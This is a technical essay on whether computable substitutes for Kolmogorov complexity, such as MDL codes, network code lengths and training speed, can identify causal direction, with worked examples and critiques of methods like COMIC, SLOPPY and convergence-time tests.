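Changing the form of the answer also helped. With the same tools, GPT-5-Thinking scored 79% on the ten random bits when it had to supply the labels itself and 100% when it had to write a program. A program can be tested on examples with known labels and discarded if it fails.

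### Noise, many variables and images

Noise can hide a term in the true formula. Kahlmeyer and colleagues give the example of x² and x² + log x at large x. At x = 100, the logarithm changes the result by only 0.05%, so slight noise makes the two formulas indistinguishable. Minimising description length then selects the shorter one, even if the longer one is true. In *EditSR* (2026), several programs that did well on clean data lost more accuracy than others as the noise increased.

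Adding variables greatly increases the number of candidate formulas. With 50 variables instead of two, the number of trees with three operators rises from 25,920 to about 2.2 billion. Some programs look for symmetries or substitutions that eliminate variables, but this works only if the law has them.

Many everyday prediction tasks may also have no short rule to find. Singhal and colleagues tested five ordinary tabular datasets, including one on incomes and one on diabetes, again with 200 examples each. The proposed programs had the highest accuracy on one of the five. TabPFN, a network trained in advance on many other tables, was best or tied for best among all methods on two. The program method was competitive, but it did not have the large advantage it had on the algorithmic tasks.

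Raw images combine all these difficulties. The widest dataset in the updated SRBench has 51 columns, whereas a small CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. No single pixel means much, and it is hard to describe a cat using arithmetic on pixels. A program that recognises cats would probably have to contain a lot of detail about how they look. A network can store that detail in its weights, but a search that tries programs in order of length would never reach a program that long.

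## Does the independence of causal mechanisms survive computable substitutes for Kolmogorov complexity?

A search for short programs can find a rule that links two variables, but we can't tell from the rule's length which variable is the cause. The argument that causal descriptions are the shortest needs a further assumption, which is stated in terms of K and is therefore uncomputable. Every computable substitute for K preserves only part of the argument.

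### The postulate and what follows from it

Suppose X causes Y. P(X) then describes a source that emits values, and P(Y | X) describes a machine that turns each value into an effect. If the designs of the source and the machine had something in common, there would have to be a causal link between them beyond the values that pass from one to the other. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore postulate that the shortest description of the joint distribution consists of separate shortest descriptions of the two parts:

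K(P(X, Y)) = K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)).

This is the algorithmic independence of conditionals. Here and below, comparisons of K hold up to a constant.

In *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, Marx and Vreeken illustrate the idea with the altitudes and temperatures of cities. Lifting a city into the air would change its temperature by the same rule as before, but heating every house in the city would not change its altitude.

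The rest of the argument is a proof. Anyone who has P(Y) and P(X | Y) can multiply them to get the joint distribution, so for any two variables

K(P(X, Y)) ≤ K(P(Y)) + K(P(X | Y)).

If X causes Y, the postulate lets us replace the left side:

K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) ≤ K(P(Y)) + K(P(X | Y)).

*On the entropy production of time series with unidirectional linearity* (2009) points out that Occam's razor can't replace the postulate, because a general preference for simple models gives no reason to apply that preference to P(effect | cause) instead of P(cause | effect).

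The inequality allows the two descriptions to be equally long, and the backward description is at most twice as long as the causal one. This limit holds because P(Y) and P(X | Y) can each be computed from the joint distribution, so neither needs a longer description than the joint distribution.

The postulate is also stricter than a rule that picks the direction with the shorter description. In the earlier example of a coin that shifts a bell curve, the backward description repeats constants, which is enough to reject it without examining the forward one. If the S-shaped curve had a position and steepness unrelated to the two humps, the joint distribution would need all five numbers, and the backward direction would be acceptable. The postulate can also reject both directions. Janzing and Schölkopf construct a case in which a hidden string of n bits shapes both variables. Describing either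 direction then takes 2n bits, but describing the joint distribution takes only n, which suggests a common cause.

### A function and its inverse

Let f be a computable one-to-one function on a finite set. To invert f at y, a program can compute f(x) for each x in turn and stop when the result is y. This program consists of the one for f plus a search loop of fixed length, so K(f⁻¹) is at most K(f) plus a constant. The same argument works in the other direction, so the two are equal up to a constant. This holds even if the search would take longer than the age of the universe, because K doesn't depend on running time.

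Any difference between the two directions must therefore come from the input distribution or from noise. Suppose f shuffles 1,000 items into a random order, which takes about 8,530 bits to describe. If all items are equally likely before the shuffle, they remain so afterwards, and each direction takes about 8,530 bits to describe. Now suppose instead that the probabilities fall from the first item to the last according to a short formula. P(Y) then contains the same probabilities in shuffled order. Because the shuffle can be worked out from that order, describing P(Y) takes another 8,530 bits. The full backward description is now about 17,060 bits long, close to the maximum, which is twice the length of the causal description.

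Noise can have the same effect even when the inputs are uniform. In a version of another construction by Janzing and Schölkopf, X is a string of n fair coin tosses, and each bit passes through one of two noisy channels. One channel turns 10% of the 1s into 0s, the other 40%. A random list of n bits determines which channel handles which position. The causal description contains this list once, in P(Y | X), for a total of n bits. The backward description contains it twice, for a total of 2n bits. The list appears in P(Y), because the chance of a 1 is 45% at some positions and 30% at others, and again in P(X | Y).

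When running time is limited, a short program for a function need not yield a short program for its inverse, as Finzi and colleagues note. Janzing and Schölkopf cite a model in which P(effect | cause) is quick to compute but P(cause | effect) is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. However, time-bounded measures lose a symmetry of K that much of Janzing and Schölkopf's theory relies on.

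A time limit on Kolmogorov complexity would be most useful for one-way functions. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) restates Liu and Pass's theorem that one-way functions exist only if the time-limited measure is itself hard to compute.

### A straight line with Gaussian noise

In one common case, no measure should favour either direction. Let X follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

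Y = 2X + noise,

where the noise is independent of X and also follows a bell curve with variance 1. Y then follows a bell curve with variance 5. The relation can be reversed exactly:

X = 0.4Y + noise,

where the new noise has variance 0.2 and is independent of Y. The causal description needs the numbers 1, 2 and 1, and the backward one needs 5, 0.4 and 0.2. In general, three unrelated numbers on one side become three on the other, and nothing repeats. At the same precision, both descriptions cost the same. They also fit any data equally well because they give the same joint distribution.

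A particular code can still favour one causal direction. The code for fractions that Abudy and colleagues used takes 23 bits for 1, 2 and 1 but 35 bits for 5, 0.4 and 0.2. If Y had been the cause, with the second set of numbers, the data would have looked the same and the code would still have favoured X as the cause. Unlike real evidence, this 12-bit advantage doesn't grow with the amount of data.

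### Codes for models and data

The postulate is about true distributions, but in practice we have only samples x and y. Compressing the samples as well as possible doesn't help, because the shortest description of both has the same length whichever comes first. Marx and Vreeken restore the difference by describing the model and the data separately:

K(P(X)) + K(x | P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) + K(y | x, P(Y | X)).

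They proved that the expected value of this sum is K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) plus the entropy of the joint distribution. The entropy is the same in both directions, so comparing the expected sums favors the same direction as the original inequality. The proof covers variables with finitely many values and rational probabilities, and it assumes that the code uses the true distributions.

The guarantee can fail if the code uses the data to shorten the description of the model. In the shuffle example, a code could infer the shuffle from how often each item appears in a large sample of Y. It would then need almost no bits to describe P(X | Y), and the backward total would fall from 17,060 bits to 8,530, equal to the forward total. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applies the inequality to text by compressing the causes first and then the effects given the causes, or the reverse,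 without counting the bits of the given text again in the second step. Its comparison needs a compressor that can't learn the mechanism from that given text.

MDL methods replace K with the length L in some restricted code, and the theorem doesn't cover this substitution. A restricted code may have no short description of one of the two directions. Suppose a pump sets the volume of a round balloon, and the volume determines the radius. In a code that contains only polynomials, the volume is a single term, a multiple of the radius cubed, but approximating the radius from the volume takes many terms. If the descriptions of the two marginal distributions are about the same length, a method using this code will select the radius as the cause. If the code also contains cube roots, this advantage disappears. Kolmogorov complexity would give the two formulas the same length up to a constant.

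*Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) uses a more refined code. The stochastic complexity of a dataset is the number of bits needed to encode it with the best-fitting model in a class, plus a penalty that grows with the number of different datasets the class could fit well. This removes arbitrary choices about how to encode the parameters, but the measure still depends on the choice of class.

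With two yes-or-no variables and a separate table of probabilities for each value of the cause, either direction needs three probabilities and fits any dataset equally well. K would therefore usually give a tie, but stochastic complexity does not. In 1,000 cases where X is split 500 to 500 and Y 100 to 900, the code is about 0.7 bits shorter when Y is treated as the cause, whatever the relation between the variables. This difference is too small to be much evidence of causal direction. It arises because the penalty for a table grows with the number of cases it covers, and the penalties for tables of 100 and 900 cases add up to slightly less than those for two tables of 500.

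### Compressors

Another option is to keep the form of the theory and change the measure of information. Steudel, Janzing and Schölkopf (2010), in *Causal Markov condition for submodular information measures*, allow any measure R that meets three conditions. Having no objects gives no information, and adding objects never lowers R. The third condition, submodularity, is that for any two collections s and t,

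R(s) + R(t) ≥ R(s and t together) + R(their overlap).

Entropy meets these conditions, Kolmogorov complexity nearly does, and so does the number of different words in a set of texts.

The causal Markov condition survives. It holds that once we know an object's direct causes, the things it does not affect carry no further information about it. Steudel and colleagues proved this for mechanisms that create no new information as measured by the information measure R, provided the noise terms are independent. The choice of R therefore determines which mechanisms the proof covers. If R counts the different words in a text, for example, one permitted mechanism is an author who combines words from earlier texts with a vocabulary of their own.

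Under a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, a permitted mechanism is one that assembles a text from a few long pieces of its causes. Such a measure easily detects copying, but it would miss encryption, because the encrypted text shares no long pieces with the plain text.

The inequality between the two directions does not survive. Steudel and colleagues define R(y | x) as R(x, y) − R(x), so

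R(x) + R(y | x) = R(x, y) = R(y) + R(x | y)

for every pair of objects. The Markov condition can't decide between the directions either, because both allow the two objects to be dependent. With three objects it sometimes can. If a and c are independent but both depend on b, and no other objects are involved, the arrows run from a and c to b.

Real compressors meet the conditions only approximately. The Lempel–Ziv score of two texts depends on which comes first, and Steudel and colleagues only hypothesise that such violations are negligible for long strings. If a compressor gives different totals for the two orders, the difference may therefore be an artefact of the compressor.

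### Smoothness

Janzing and Schölkopf also describe an earlier rule that chooses the direction with the smaller value of

C(P(cause)) + C(P(effect | cause)),

where C is some other measure of complexity. One version uses kernel methods. A kernel is a formula for how similar two inputs are, and it defines a norm that is large for functions that change a lot between similar inputs. Of all these substitutes, such a norm is the closest to the preference of gradient descent for smooth functions.

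This substitute also keeps the least of the original argument. The proof of the inequality relied on combining descriptions of the parts into a description of the whole. A norm is not a description length, so the claim that the causal side is smaller becomes an empirical conjecture.

Janzing (2007), in *On causally asymmetric versions of Occam's Razor and their relation to thermodynamics*, gives some support for the idea that the independence of causal mechanisms survives computable substitutes. He reports that in real data, P(effect | cause) tends to be smoother than P(cause | effect). He traces this to thermodynamics, because noise from the environment is typically uncorrelated with a system before they interact, but not afterwards.

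The balloon is a counterexample. If we scale radius and volume to run from 0 to 1, the volume is the cube of the radius, and the square of its slope averages 1.8. The radius is the cube root of the volume, and the square of its slope has an infinite average. Comparing these averages again leads us to infer that the radius is the cause. A different kernel or a different scale for the variables could change this result. On logarithmic scales, for example, the relation is a straight line.

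### Code lengths from networks

Bayesian methods express the postulate as an assumption about probabilities. Dhir, Power and van der Wilk (2023), in *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection*, give each direction a prior over its possible cause distributions and mechanisms. The prior must be separable, so learning P(cause) gives no information about P(effect | cause). Each direction's code length is then −log₂ of the average probability it gives the data under its prior.

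Even when both directions can fit every dataset perfectly, their averages can differ, because a prior that is separable in one direction usually isn't separable in the other. Dhir and colleagues can estimate the probability of an error if the prior is right, but if it is wrong, the inferred direction can be wrong. They also find that the method offers little benefit for linear relations.

*Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression* (Tran, Duong and colleagues, 2025) computes such code lengths with neural networks. Its method, COMIC, trains one small network to predict Y from X and another to predict X from Y. Each network outputs the centre and width of a bell curve for the variable it predicts. The objective is the bits for the weights plus the bits for the data, the same form that Shaw and colleagues used for transformers.

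Before training, COMIC rescales both variables to mean 0 and variance 1, and it encodes the presumed cause with a standard normal distribution. That code's length depends only on the mean and variance, so it is the same for both variables and cancels out. *Identifying Causal Direction via Dense Functional Classes* (2025) also drops the codes for the causes, by assuming a uniform distribution. Both methods therefore compare only the two conditional codes, but in the shuffle example P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) had equal complexity and the whole difference was in the marginal distributions.

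The fixed code for the cause also introduces a bias. Suppose there were unlimited data and each network could fit its conditional distribution perfectly. The conditional code would then be shorter in the direction whose cause has the higher entropy, since

H(X) + H(Y | X) = H(Y) + H(X | Y).

Among distributions with the same variance, the Gaussian (bell curve) has the highest entropy. The method would therefore choose the variable closer to a Gaussian as the cause, whatever the mechanism. COMIC's networks can't fit every conditional distribution, which limits this effect, but Tran and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards "more Gaussian" causes.

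They also prove that the two directions are not equivalent models, so the scores differ for at least one dataset. This is much weaker than a guarantee that the true direction has the shorter code.

Prequential coding doesn't require choosing a prior over weights. But in the theorem of Yang and colleagues, the description length it bounds depends on which weights the training algorithm tends to produce. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) likewise notes that the code depends on the learning algorithm. Changing the optimiser could therefore reverse the inferred causal direction, and the code length partly measures how fast a network learns in each direction.

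### Real causes and effects

The Tübingen collection contains 108 pairs of real variables with known causal directions, from fields such as meteorology, biology and economics. Tran and colleagues tested a dozen methods or variants on the 99 pairs that have a single continuous cause and effect, and on simulated data. One of the older methods, SLOPPY, fits curves in both directions and adds a penalty for each parameter. The penalty is about 1.4 bits in the version called AIC, and about 5 bits for 1,000 measurements in the version called BIC. Some of the shares of correct verdicts were:

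| Method | Real pairs | Simulated, multiplicative noise | Simulated, four kinds of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLOPPY, AIC penalty | 71% | 4% | 90% |
| SLOPPY, BIC penalty | 61% | 96% | 46% |
| COMIC, 20 hidden units | 87% | 100% | 89% |
| COMIC, 500 hidden units | 64% | 100% | 82% |
| COMIC, cause encoded by a mixture of bell curves | 91% | 100% | 97% |
| COMIC, cause encoded uniformly at the data's resolution | 80% | 79% | 86% |

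Changing only SLOPPY's penalty reversed at least 92 of the 100 verdicts on the data with multiplicative noise. On the data with four kinds of noise, the lighter penalty did far better. Neither penalty is closer to Kolmogorov complexity in general, so a user could not have chosen between them from theory alone.

With only 99 real pairs, the difference between 87% and 91% could be chance, but the drop to 64% with a wider network is too large to be. Tran and colleagues link the drop to a known fault of this training method, which can stop very wide networks from learning from the data. When this happens, the code length is a poor estimate of the network's complexity, and the verdict changes for reasons unrelated to the variables.

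COMIC's 87% is well above chance, so these data contain an asymmetry that a computable code can detect. Counting the bits for the weights helps detect it, since accuracy fell substantially when Tran and colleagues compared only how well the networks fit. But COMIC's codes for the two candidate causes cancel out, and its proof of identifiability doesn't use the postulate. Its success therefore supports the narrower claim that in many real pairs, a small network can describe the effect given the cause in fewer bits than the cause given the effect.

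## Do networks learn causal mechanisms more readily than non-causal patterns?

If a code length partly measures how fast a network learns, one could time the training in each direction instead of computing the code length. Another kind of test keeps the direction fixed and gives the network several features that predict the label, only one of which causes it.

### Timing the two directions

Tamim (2026), in *Causal Direction from Convergence Time*, trains one network to predict Y from X and another to predict X from Y. Tamim infers the causal direction from which network's error on held-out data falls below a fixed threshold in fewer steps. If a network never reaches the threshold, its training stops at a maximum number of steps, which counts as its time.

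The method assumes that Y = f(X) + noise, where the noise is independent of X and f is nonlinear and one-to-one. It also requires rescaling both variables to mean 0 and variance 1. Tamim tested it on simulated data with six combinations of network and optimiser, and five random seeds for each. The threshold was a mean squared error of 0.05.

| Mechanism, plus noise | Correct verdicts out of 30 |
|---|---|
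| sin X | 30 |
| e^(X/2) | 30 |
| X³, rescaled | 26 |
| X³, not rescaled | 6 |
| X² | 30 |
| 2X | 0 |

Tamim lists three cases in which the method fails: data that has not been rescaled, functions that are not one-to-one (such as X²), and linear relations with Gaussian noise. On the Tübingen pairs, the paper reports 96% accuracy, higher than that of any COMIC variant.

### Faster learning or a lower floor?

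Even a perfect network has some error, because its input doesn't fully determine its target. This lowest achievable error can differ between the two directions, so a fixed error threshold can favour one direction even when both networks learn at the same rate.

Suppose both errors start at 1 and approach their floors L at the same rate r:

error after t steps = L + (1 − L)e^(−rt).

Suppose the floors are 0.03 in the forward direction and 0.06 in the backward one. Only the forward network ever reaches a threshold of 0.05. Both reach a threshold of 0.07, but the backward network needs over 40% more steps because it has to get much closer to its floor. A test of speed alone would count the steps each network takes to cover, say, 90% of the distance to its own floor.

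Blöbaum, Janzing and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of cause-effect inference by comparing regression errors*, had already shown that the floors often differ in this way. On a scatter plot, an almost exact relation looks like a thick line. The error in predicting the effect is the line's vertical thickness, and the error in predicting the cause is its horizontal thickness. Where the slope is ½, the line is twice as thick horizontally as vertically, so the squared error is four times as large. For an increasing function φ and slight noise of constant size, with both variables scaled to run from 0 to 1,

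backward floor / forward floor ≈ average of 1/φ′(cause)².

If φ has a slope of ½ on one half of the range and 1½ on the other, and the cause is spread evenly, the ratio is (4 + 4/9)/2, or about 2.2. The flatter half adds more error than the steeper half removes. Blöbaum and colleagues proved that, under a version of the independence postulate, the ratio is never below 1 and equals 1 only when φ is a straight line.

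The same reasoning applies to Tamim's tests. For e^(X/2) with a standard normal X and slight noise, the formula gives a ratio of about 2.4 between the floors once both variables have variance 1. For the linear mechanism with Gaussian noise, the floors are equal. The method was never right in that case, while guessing would have been right about 15 times, so the two networks were probably tied.

Without rescaling, the method chose the wrong direction for X³ in 24 of 30 runs, which also looks like an effect of the threshold. The unscaled Y has a variance of about 15, so the forward network has to explain 99.7% of the variation in Y to reach an error of 0.05, while the backward network only has to explain 95% of the variation in X.

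Tamim gives two incompatible accounts of X². In one, the method gives the right answer in all 30 runs, though for the wrong reason. In the other, the backward network learns to predict zero within 25 steps, so the method gives the wrong answer. But on rescaled data, always predicting zero gives an error of 1, twenty times the threshold, so a network that did this would keep training until it reached the cap. We should therefore expect the right answer under the stated rule. Blöbaum and colleagues likewise expect a larger difference in error when a function is not one-to-one, since Y = 1 doesn't determine whether X was 1 or −1.

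Tamim also offers a proof that the forward network needs fewer steps on average. The proof assumes that both errors approach their floors at a rate set by the same constant, so it can't show that this rate differs. The rest of the argument relies on the backward direction having a higher floor and less regular gradient noise, but the proof never establishes that the backward floor is higher, and sometimes it isn't. Suppose the cause almost always lies near one of the two ends of its range, and the function has a slope of 2 there and is flatter in between. With slight noise, the backward floor is then about a quarter of the forward one. This case can satisfy all of Tamim's assumptions about the data, though it violates the independence postulate.

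Another step of the proof compares networks at different stages of training. It contrasts a backward network short of its optimum, whose errors are still correlated with its input, with a forward network approaching its own optimum, whose errors are losing this correlation. At the optimum, the backward network's errors are also uncorrelated with its input, but unlike the forward network's, their typical size can vary with the input.

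The floor doesn't explain everything in the experiments. In one run on rescaled X³, the forward network crossed the threshold after 161 steps, while the backward network levelled off just above it and ran to the cap of 3,000. But over 30 runs, the backward networks averaged 717 steps and the forward networks 323. With that average, at most seven of the backward networks can have reached the cap. Some of the gap between the averages may reflect a real difference in speed, but step counts at a single threshold can't separate this from the effect of the floor.

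The 96% on real pairs is also hard to interpret. With a threshold of 0.05, a network must explain 95% of the variation in its target, which is impossible for many noisy relations. Both networks would then stop at the cap, and the method doesn't define a result for a tie. Tamim reports that most pairs scored close to zero.

Comparing errors works on real data without any timing. Blöbaum and colleagues fitted the same kind of function in both directions and chose the direction with the smaller error as the causal one. On 100 of the Tübingen pairs, this was clearly more accurate than five other methods and about as accurate as a sixth, based on MDL. The best function was ax² + c, even though it is far too simple to describe most of the relations. Blöbaum and colleagues speculate that a simple function already fits fairly well in the causal direction, while the backward relation needs a more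 complicated one, but they say that a clear explanation is still lacking. If they are right, a limited learner would find causal relations easier to fit.

Training can also be harder in one direction for reasons unrelated to the floor. For example, transformers had difficulty running rule 30 backwards because the rule is hard to invert, but many causal mechanisms are easy to invert.

### Relearning after a change

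A causal model may have an advantage only when something changes. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, give the example of rain and umbrellas. A change in the weather alters how often people open umbrellas, but it doesn't alter how they respond to rain. A model made of P(rain) and P(umbrella | rain) then needs to update only P(rain), whereas a model made of P(umbrella) and P(rain | umbrella) usually has to update both parts.

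Bengio and colleagues trained the causal model and the backward model on one distribution, where they did equally well, and then changed the distribution of the cause. For two variables with N possible values each, the causal model then has to relearn N − 1 numbers and the backward model N² − 1, which is 9 against 99 when N = 10. In 10,000 runs of this experiment, the causal model typically adapted faster. The difference was largest in the first 10 to 20 examples and eventually disappeared. Bengio and colleagues used it to find the causal direction, with a method that gradually raises the probability assigned to the model that predicts the new data better while adapting.

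The number of parameters that have to change doesn't fully explain the advantage, because standard guarantees for SGD don't depend on it. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues, 2020) uses a guarantee that depends mainly on δ, the squared distance between the old parameters and the new best ones. In the paper's models, the parameters are scores, and a value's probability is proportional to e raised to its score.

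When only the distribution of the cause changes, δ is always at least K times as large for the backward model, where K is the number of possible values. Bayes' rule shows why:

log P(x | y) = log P(x) + log P(y | x) − log P(y).

The backward model has a separate list of scores for each of the K values of y. A change in P(x) shifts each list by as much as it shifts the causal model's single list.

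When the change affects the mechanism, the advantage can reverse. Let X be a fair coin, and let Y copy X correctly 90% of the time. Then consider two possible changes:

| Change | δ for the causal model | δ for the backward model |
|---|---|---|
| X is 1 in 90% of cases instead of 50% | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| Y ignores X and is 1 in 90% of cases | 9.7 | 7.2 |

After the second change, the causal model has to relearn its mechanism, and the backward model starts closer to its new optimum than the causal model does to its own. This holds in the example whenever Y no longer depends on X and Y's new distribution is not uniform. If that distribution is uniform, both models start equally far from their new optima.

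Le Priol and colleagues confirmed the reversal in simulations with 20 possible values. Under one way of generating random mechanisms, the causal model adapted faster after changes to the cause, and the backward model adapted faster after changes to the effect. The causal model's advantage was larger, so it also adapted faster on an equal mixture of both changes. But this way of generating mechanisms tends to make the effect's distribution more even than the cause's, which is enough to reveal the causal direction. When they removed this clue, the causal model had only a slight advantage after changes to the cause and none after changes to the effect. Simulations with normally distributed variables gave a similar result.

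Later work also finds a modest and conditional advantage. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) found that causal neural models adapted slightly faster than other modular models, mostly by updating the parts that had changed. With three variables, *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) derives equal adaptation speeds for causal and non-causal models when the only change is in an attribute whose distribution both models store separately. *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations* (2022) compares the models' losses on the changed data, which takes less time than measuring adaptation speed.

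These experiments test how quickly trained models adapt to a change, which is a narrower question than whether networks learn causal mechanisms more readily. Both models learn the original distribution before the timing starts, and their designers have divided them into a part for each mechanism. After a change to the cause, the causal model adapts faster because it doesn't have to relearn the mechanism. An ordinary image classifier isn't divided this way.

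### A cause and two shortcuts

Marty and colleagues tested what happens when a causal feature competes with others inside one network. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. Each picture contained up to three kinds of clue:

- The shape of the digit, which causes the label.
- Its colour, red or green. In one of two environments, red goes with large digits, and in the other it goes with small ones.
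- A watermark in the last column of pixels. Each environment has its own set of random patterns, so a network that memorises them can identify the environment and then read the label from the colour.

Their theory treats the network as a learner that minimises the length of a two-part code, like Alice's message. The switch from one feature to another then comes at

N = extra bits for the better model / bits it saves per label.

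Suppose that random errors flip 15% of the labels and that three quarters of the pictures come from one environment. The digit's shape then predicts the recorded label correctly 85% of the time, and colour alone does so 75% of the time. Colour and watermark together always predict it correctly, because the colour follows the recorded label even when that label is wrong. The model lengths below are invented for illustration.

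| Features used | Bits for the model | Bits per label | Total for 1,000 labels | Total for 5,000 | Total for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 50 | 0.81 | 861 | 4,106 | 8,163 |
| Digit shape | 500 | 0.61 | 1,110 | 3,549 | 6,598 |
| Colour and watermark | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The digit model takes 450 more bits than the colour model but saves about 0.20 bits per label, so it becomes the better choice at about 2,230 labels. The watermark model becomes better than both at about 7,380 labels, so with more data than that the learner stops using the digit, which is the causal feature.

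This range can also be empty. If the watermark model took 1,500 bits instead of 5,000, the learner would switch directly from colour to watermark at about 1,790 labels. It would never use the digit's shape, even though the shape is still the cause.

Marty and colleagues tested the two ends of the range separately. In one set-up, there was no watermark, the digit always gave the right label, and colour was right 75% of the time. In the other, 15% of the labels were flipped, each environment had 50 watermarks, and the environments were equally common, which made colour alone useless. They trained small networks on datasets of many sizes. To find which feature a network used, they shuffled one feature at a time among the test pictures and measured how much accuracy fell.

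The networks switched from relying on colour to relying on the digit in the first set-up, and from the digit to the watermark in the second, at about the predicted dataset sizes. Across all variations of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The first switch took less data when the colour was less reliable, and the second took more data when there were more watermarks. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch because it considers only models that use one kind of solution at a time.

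They also suggest that pretraining on varied data could shorten the description of the causal model, so that networks learn it instead of a non-causal pattern from fewer labels. But their experiments used only networks trained from random weights.

### Simple for the network

The experiment supports a trade-off between model length and accuracy, but the lengths are not Kolmogorov complexities. Marty and colleagues estimated them by prequential coding, using networks trained on data in which only one kind of feature was informative. A feature therefore has a short description if this kind of network learns it from few examples. The prediction isn't circular, because they measured each feature separately before predicting which would win when the features competed. But the experiment shows that a code based on the network predicts which features the network uses, and a code based on a general-purpose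 programming language might not.

The watermarks show how different the two codes can be, since the digit rule was simpler for the networks but the watermark rule is probably simpler by Kolmogorov complexity. Instead of listing all 100 watermark patterns, a program could scramble each one with a fixed function and a seed, chosen so that the first bit of the result gives the right environment for every pattern. About one seed in 2¹⁰⁰ would work, so writing down a suitable one takes only about 100 bits, although finding it by trial would be hopeless. A program that recognises handwritten digits probably needs far more. The watermark rule would then be both simpler and more accurate, and a preference for low Kolmogorov complexity would never favour the digit rule.

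A second reason the watermark rule may be hard for gradient descent is that neither the colour nor the watermark predicts the label by itself when the environments are equally common. The label is in effect the parity of two hidden bits, the colour and the environment, so learning only one of them does not improve a network's predictions. This difficulty affects an estimate based on training but hardly affects a program's length.

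### What difference does being the cause make?

The theory of Marty and colleagues does not refer to causation. If the colour had caused the label and the digit's shape had only been correlated with it, the same pictures and labels would have produced the same networks. This holds for ordinary training in general, because the weights depend on the data and the training procedure, not on how the data came about. Whether a feature causes the label can affect what a network learns only if it also affects the data.

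Tests of causal direction detect an asymmetry between predicting the effect from the cause and predicting the cause from the effect. When a relation is nonlinear and its slope is unrelated to how common each value of the cause is, predicting the effect often has a lower minimum error. The effect is then more predictable, but the mechanism isn't necessarily easier to learn. The asymmetry disappears for linear relations with Gaussian noise, and it can indicate the wrong causal direction when the slope and the distribution of the cause are related.

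The digit experiment offered a different clue to which feature was causal. The shape's relationship to the label stayed the same across environments, while the colour's reversed. The networks trained on a mixture of both environments, with a loss that rewarded correct labels but not rules that worked equally well in each environment. A training method that knew which environment each picture came from could reward that stability. In ordinary training, the networks relied on the causal feature only when it was easy enough to learn and accurate enough for the amount of data.
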